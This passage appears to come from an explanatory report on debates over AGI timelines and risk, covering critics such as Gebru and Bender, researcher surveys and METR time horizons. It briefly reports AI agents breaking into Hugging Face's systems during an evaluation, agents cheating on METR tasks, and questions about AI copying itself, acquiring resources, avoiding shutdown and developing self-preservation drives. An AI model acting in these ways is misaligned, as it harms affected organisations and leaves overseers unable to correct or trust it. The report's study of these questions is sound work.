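Erdil expected more gaps to appear as researchers closed the known ones. The previous decade's successes had also relied on a roughly billionfold increase in computing power, which companies could not repeat. He thought that if they managed another thousandfold increase by 2030, it might solve one more large problem, though not necessarily agency.

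He supported this with puzzles that most people would find easy. In one, a password is hidden in one of ten files, finding it pays $3, and opening each file costs $1. Finding it costs $5.50 on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but LLMs of the time opened the files anyway. Erdil thought such failures revealed a deep gap, because the same models could recall obscure theorems. Barnett thought engineers could probably fix them.

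In 2023, Erdil thought that AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away. By the time of the podcast, he had moved his estimate to around 2055 because AI's mathematical ability and AI companies' revenue had both grown faster than he expected. When Barnett asked why he had not shortened his timeline further, Erdil said he had seen no comparable progress in agency.

By November 2026, when he debated Kokotajlo, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. His earlier forecast was for a slightly different milestone, AI that can do any remote job, so the apparent shift of 15 years is only a rough guide. The shift still makes Barnett's question harder to answer, because a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction has probably been giving too little weight to something. But 2040 is still more than a decade later than Kokotajlo expects, and an economy growing at 5% a year could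 take even longer to reach full automation if companies need time to reorganize around the technology.

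## The case that talk of AGI draws attention from present harms

Marcus, LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor argue about how soon AI will transform society. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think this is the wrong question. Gebru, a former Google researcher, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist. They believe nobody has defined AGI well enough to forecast it and that predictions of it serve the companies that make them. They also think extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does through discrimination, bad working conditions and concentrated power.

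### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender and others, known as "Stochastic Parrots", its nickname for LLMs. Its authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

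On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the "powerful digital minds" in the letter were imaginary. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to make products that enriched a few, synthetic media was spreading everywhere, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They also argued that describing software as a mind is itself harmful, because users trust its output too much and blame the software for harm instead of the company that built it.

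Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. They added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make those decisions either. They wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatized by filtering AI output.

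### A vague word and the people it helps

Bender's complaint about AGI starts with the term "AI". *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that the term does not name a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer workshop. He wanted a name that would cover several existing fields and keep out Norbert Wiener, who led a neighboring one, according to Bender and Hanna's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*. Bender thinks the term is still mainly a way to raise money. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

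"AGI" is even vaguer. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new, transhuman form of life. This vagueness is a problem for forecasts that date AGI without defining it, but much less of one for those that avoid the term. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for instance, forecast an automated coder, which anyone can understand without a theory of intelligence.

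Some of the critics' allies think the critics also use the word "AI" too loosely. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that people who protest against "AI" as one thing reinforce the companies' picture of a single, powerful agent.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, examines who gains from warnings of catastrophe in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay Noema published in December 2025. He argues that executives who give these warnings cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that calls for enormous investment, little regulation and few people making the decisions. He thinks a forecast of AGI in 5 to 20 years is convenient for them because it is soon enough to justify spending now and late enough to put off accountability. In his account, investors keep the profits if AGI arrives,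 while the public is left with much of the cost of the data centers if it doesn't.

His main example is OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had concerns about Altman's candor, but Microsoft, the company's largest funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it "was never about saving humanity". The episode shows that investors and employees could overrule the people who were supposed to restrain the company, but not that warnings about extinction had brought in the investment.

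*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT drew in the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry. A company's motive is also no evidence of whether its warning is true, and Hinton and Bengio give the same warning without a laboratory to promote. Gebru's version is particularly hard to test because it seems to count opposite decisions as evidence of the same motive. In an interview with Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had amplified talk of catastrophe because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defense contracts. She then said they were using the same talk as an excuse not to sell shares.

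### Whose expertise counts

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, give a historical reason not to defer to AI experts. They begin with the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023. Less than two weeks later, the United Nations Secretary-General said that the world must take the scientists' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini think he treated the signatories' view as that of experts in general, and so overlooked a more basic disagreement about whether AGI will transform society at all.

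They call the people who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and trace their reasoning back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil refined the idea by arguing that although each technology eventually levels off, following an S-curve, a steeper one replaces it, so progress as a whole remains exponential.

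Skeptics have extrapolated just as badly. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%.

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who predicts a transformation has to answer three questions that knowledge of computers cannot settle. The first is whether something that is not alive can be intelligent, and whether people could tell. The second is how far ahead anyone can forecast technology. The third is whether innovations will arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back, so that progress accelerates rather than stagnates. On the third question, they cite economists' work suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and they blame universities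 for leaving such questions to the technology industry.

Their argument works well against Kurzweil, who extends his law back to the Big Bang, but less well against the forecasts that now dominate the debate. Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate depended on only a few more doublings, not on a law of history. Researchers can also measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, so part of the question about bottlenecks can be tested.

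Critics of AGI talk also argue that risk researchers who warn that AGI is close may be encouraging the race they want to stop. In the critics' view, companies and governments will do whatever they can to build AGI first if they believe that it is inevitable and that the winner will gain a great advantage. If AGI then arrives, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it would.

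### Facts and values

Researchers can test some of the critics' claims. An experiment can show whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about discrimination. Budgets, laws and news archives can show, though less easily, whether institutions changed their priorities. No experiment could settle the critics' moral claims, which are that documented harm to people alive today should come before speculative harm on a larger scale, and that people who live with a technology's effects should help govern it.

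Gebru and colleagues attributed the pause letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Concern about extinction does not depend on that view, however. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is

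0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives

without counting anyone who has yet to be born. A critic can reply that somebody made up the 1%, which is a dispute about facts. Or they can deny that such a calculation should outrank harm people can already see, which is a dispute about values. Showing that the 1% was well founded would answer only the first reply.

### The distraction experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract readers from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 PNAS paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses beforehand. The studies had 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and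 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

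Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
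|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

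This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or job losses, but it cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also rate every harm as a serious worry, whereas editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

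The evidence on institutions is thinner and more mixed. O'Sullivan points to the 2023 American executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labor but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. He also cites the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks. These examples show that governments spent time on future systems, but not that they would otherwise have spent it on warehouse workers. Funding for the critics' own work did not immediately stop, either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021.

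Extinction warnings may not move the public very much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and concluded that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting mobilization, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, risk researchers would gain support by talking about present harms.

### Rules that both sides want

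Many risk researchers think the two sets of worries reinforce each other, a view stated in the title of the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The demands made in 2023 partly support this view, since the pause letter's signatories and Gebru's group both wanted watermarks and legal responsibility for companies whose AI does harm. Their fears also overlap. Tegmark's third route to extinction, in which competition gradually removes ordinary people from power, begins with something close to the concentration of power that Gebru describes.

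The critics answer that agreeing on a few rules does not settle who gets to decide. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, is more sympathetic than most critics to people who work on AI risk. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes them as well-meaning experts, not frauds. But he thinks they win agreement by using words such as "safety" that leave politics out, so lawmakers discuss how to stop AGI from controlling society and avoid asking how AI companies might control it. He also fears that talk of imminent superhuman AI persuades officials to trust brittle systems with work they cannot do.

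Bender and Hanna reject the alliance altogether. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), an episode of their podcast, they criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on existential risk with Tegmark. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (November 2026), they attacked leading Democrats for moving closer to the industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". Sanders is an odd example of distraction, because he has campaigned against concentrated wealth throughout his career and his interest in extinction has not obviously replaced that.

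### How the critics answered the AI of 2026

In January 2026 Bender responded to the charge that critics like her were in denial about what AI can do. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, had said he would like more critics to test AI on the hardest cases they could find. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) refused, writing that it was not her job to set up tests that companies could use to prove their products useful. Her refusal fits her view that the real subject is the industry's power. It also means her skepticism gives little guidance on how close AGI is, unlike that of Marcus or Chollet, who named tests that a machine could pass.

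Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release. Bender called such statements "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", in a BBC article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. Gebru and Bender responded to both events in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, a September essay in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the break-in mainly revealed poor security, that AI's recent mathematical results were less original than they looked, and that phrases like "rogue model" let companies shift the blame to their products.

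The point about mathematics was out of date within weeks, after OpenAI published hundreds of new results in October and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The point about security is true but not very reassuring, since many organizations have poor security and an agent that can exploit it endangers all of them. The argument about blame has held up best. A company that builds a more capable agent is more to blame when the agent does harm, and the argument doesn't depend on the agent being weak.

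Other critics no longer rely on claims that AI is weak. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) accepts that AI is real but does not believe in the future its promoters describe. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype is harmful because it entrenches the industry's power, whether or not it describes AI accurately. His remedy is to organize against the companies instead of teaching people how AI works.

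Gebru still holds the older position. She told Duran in November that she still has to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", and that when they ask how she knows, she says she is not the person they should be asking. That is a fair answer to claims about machine gods, since whoever predicts one should supply the evidence, but it does not answer narrower claims that other people can check, such as that an AI has proved a theorem or broken into a network.

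## What surveys of researchers show, and why experts disagree

Only a tiny share of the people who study AI argue about AGI in public, and their views may not be typical. Surveys are the best evidence of what the others think. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of these surveys. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people and what will follow.

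### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks in its main question about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than AGI, and defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked respondents when such machines would be feasible, even if nobody had put them to use. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Because "every task" includes physical ones, this is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI, and a researcher might reasonably expect AGI some years before high-level machine intelligence.

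According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought such machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability of having them in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. It publishes the year when the average curve reaches 50%, but no respondent need have given that year a 50% chance. If half the respondents were 90% sure of such machines by 2047 and the other half gave them a 10% chance, the published date would be 2047.

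| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task | Years ahead | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 5% |

(In its first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the project gave the date as 2059.)

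Researchers hardly changed their forecast between 2016 and 2022, then brought it forward by 13 years in 2023. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), leaves open whether they were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away. The surveys do not fit that habit very well, because it would keep the distance constant, and the distance fell from 45 years to 38 and then 24. Only the last figure is in the usual range. The 13-year shift also came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it looks like a response to evidence. But if one year's products could change the forecast that much, researchers probably had little basis for the earlier date.

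AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One answer was already badly out of date. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasts, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but that it took less than two years. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, so the respondents' other dates may not be as far off. But every date in the series predates the progress of 2026, so none of them is a current forecast.

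### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In the same surveys, AI Impacts put a different question to another randomly chosen group of respondents. These people had to say when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any job, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers were far later:

| What machines could do | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey |
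|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

If jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents as a group put it 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same views, and nearly all of the gap must come from how it asked the questions.

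Nobody knows exactly why the wording matters so much. "Task" may suggest something small and well defined, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests a whole job, with clients, emergencies and responsibility. People who answered about occupations had also first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. People also tend to give later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given probability.

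A journalist could therefore have written in January 2024 that experts expected machines to overtake people by 2047, or by 2116, and cited the same paper for either date. A headline that says "experts expect AGI by" a certain year is incomplete without the question the experts were asked. The difference in wording moved the date about five times as far as the date for tasks moved in the year after ChatGPT's release, so comparing surveys with different questions can create a trend that does not exist or hide one that does. Comparing surveys with the same question is safer. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, so the direction of the change is much better established than either date.

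One remedy is to combine the answers and report a range. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, did this with the 2023 data and obtained a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He notes that it takes judgment to choose which kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. His range is harder to quote than a single year but shows more accurately how uncertain the researchers were. Its drawback is that it averages two sets of answers that contradict each other.

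Even specialists can misreport what a survey question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP who answer new questions every few months. It first reported that the panelists gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, they had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario came closest to the truth. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, so the figure is not a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after criticism from titotal, who had also found the errors in the AI 2027 model.

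### What a 5% chance of extinction means

The best-known result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey was that researchers saw a 5% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the ...". This includes futures in which everyone survives but people lose control for good. The question set no end date and did not assume that AI would arrive by a particular year.

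The answers behind the average also varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

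The same people were mostly hopeful. According to Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of everyone who answered. A headline writer could count this third among the optimists or among the worried and be right both times. The pessimists were similarly unsure, since 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

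Critics doubted that the respondents were typical. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who did not worry about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have given lower numbers. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. If half of the participants put the risk at 5% or more, only about 7.5% of everyone contacted is known to hold that view, and applying the result to the whole group assumes that nonrespondents would have answered similarly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey may have been skewed toward alarm.

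AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the figure on the grounds that every respondent who finished the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that four versions of the question produced similar answers, with medians of 5% and in one case 10%. This shows that the figure does not depend on one question's wording, but not what the people who never replied would have said. The 10% came from the version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered each version, but the result suggests that many were giving a rough impression of a small risk and not a calculated estimate.

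Self-selection can matter a great deal. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered almost the same question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Small changes in the wording or more than two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference from 5%, but most of it is probably because people worried about AI risk are more likely to attend such events.

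A team at University College London instead let researchers name their own concerns, asking more than 4,000 of them in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported the results under the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than half of respondents thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. Researchers' top worries therefore cannot establish that they think the risk is negligible, nor does a median of 5% mean that they worry about it a great deal.

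More recent answers suggest that researchers have become uneasy about the pace of development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. It is one of the few results from after the summer of 2026. However, the figure combines support for slowing and stopping, which are very different policies, so it doesn't show how much support each has.

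### The AAAI survey and the Metaculus questions

Skeptics more often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2025 it published a report by a panel of researchers who had surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Journalists have used the AAAI figure as evidence that AGI is far away, but the panel did not ask when AGI would arrive or how long researchers would need to find what current approaches lack. The figure is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts date of 2047. It does support the view, shared by Marcus, LeCun and Chollet, that scaling alone will not be enough. But that support depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches", which in early 2025 would have included the new reasoning models for some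 and only larger chatbots for others.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, avoids this kind of vagueness by stating in advance what will count. Under the terms of its main AGI question, one system has to do all of the following:

- hold its own in a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person and can send it text, images and sound
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, a Ferrari at 1:8 scale, from instructions written for people
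- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind that companies use in job interviews, at the first attempt.

A single system must have all the abilities. It should, for example, be able to describe its progress while it builds the car. The question resolves to the date when somebody publicly announces such a system. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier conditions, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

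In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave the full version of AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In 2020, their median estimate was about 50 years away. Like the AI Impacts dates, these figures were collected before 2026, so they don't reflect how forecasters have responded to that year's events.

Precise conditions make it possible to determine who was right, but they may test something slightly different from what people care about. An AI could do most office work and most AI research while the question stayed open because no robot had assembled the Ferrari. An AI could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold a job for a month. To resolve the question, someone also has to organize a two-hour Turing test with determined judges, which no company is obliged to do. The people on Metaculus choose to spend their free time predicting AI, so they,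 like the Harvard audience, are not a random sample.

### Tools or agents

None of these surveys explains why researchers disagree about danger. Severin Field, then on a research fellowship in Cambridge, tried to find out. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes a survey that he emailed to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these:

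| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
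| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off and that others exaggerated the risks. They also wanted companies to build AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted more caution.

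In this sample, people who worried more about AI also tended to think AGI was closer. Safety researchers were more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and much less likely to call it too distant to worry about. Marcus, by contrast, worries about AI but doesn't expect AGI soon.

The groups differed little on whether advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, but much more on whether people could simply turn it off. This suggests that many academics accept something like Bengio's argument about goals but reject the fourth premise of the case for danger, that people could not correct a capable system that had gone wrong.

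The comparison with safety researchers is weak, however. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements, and most came from the fellowship program that Field was in. The clusters also overlap more than their names suggest. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstated those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views by taking the danger seriously but thinking that Yudkowsky overstates it.

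Field also tested how well participants knew AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bengio's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which understates the number.) Another was scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among participants familiar with that term, 15% thought they could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

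He concluded that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. His data are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which means that the two share about 5% of their variation. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. Half of the participants expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although nearly two thirds did not really know the name for the theory that predicts them. LeCun, who remains unconvinced, plainly knows the theory, since he has argued against it on stage.

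If ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, explaining the arguments should reduce it. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance, and the choice of text made no clear difference. Few people change their view of the world after five minutes of reading, and with 87 participants left at that stage, about 22 for each text, Field could have detected only a large effect.

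Researchers' views may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company researchers use stronger models before anyone else and may know something that academics do not. They have also chosen to work for companies trying to build AGI, and people who expected those efforts to fail would be less likely to apply. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best AI for research to themselves, which would leave academics with even less of the evidence.

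### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, months of debate failed to bring AI experts and professional-quality forecasters together on the risk of extinction. So in the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply for what it called an adversarial collaboration, which it published in 2024. The concerned group consisted of experts on AI and related subjects. Most of the skeptical group were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

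The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for the sources of their disagreement. Neither group moved substantially toward the other. Unlike many people in Field's survey, the skeptics had spent weeks on the case for concern, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for why they still rejected it.

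The groups then looked for cruxes, events observable by 2030 that would change their minds. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the institute could calculate how much knowing the answer should be expected to narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

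A crux can have a low score even if one of the answers would be dramatic. Suppose an event has a one in ten chance of happening and would halve the gap, while its absence would leave the gap almost unchanged. The average gap afterward is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 points

which is again 1 point less than before. The result therefore means that the participants did not expect anything before 2030 to settle their argument. It does not rule out a surprise that would.

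The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100, so the answers are not directly comparable. But these skeptics evidently did not think AI was harmless. A large part of the disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong, and whether people would have time to adapt and correct their mistakes.

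With only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, the project cannot show how common either view is. Their forecasts are also more than three years old, and superforecasters no longer necessarily expect AI to improve more slowly than experts do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to reach 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030. A superforecaster who still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely therefore can't rely on AI being slow to improve at programming, and has to argue that capable AI will spread slowly or that people will be able to control it.

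## Do better test results mean AGI is closer?

The superforecasters' date of 2028 is a forecast of time horizons, the measure that METR introduced in March 2025 and that AI 2027 also uses. An ordinary benchmark gives the percentage of tasks an AI solved, which means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so people can compare it with a job. That makes it useful for forecasting AGI, but only if an hour of work on METR's tasks resembles an hour of work elsewhere.

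### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The group uses more than a hundred tasks with results that a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people with an average of about five years' experience to do the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts the task as two hours long.

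An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, which METR is trying to find. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

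GPT-5's time horizon, h, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR treats work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

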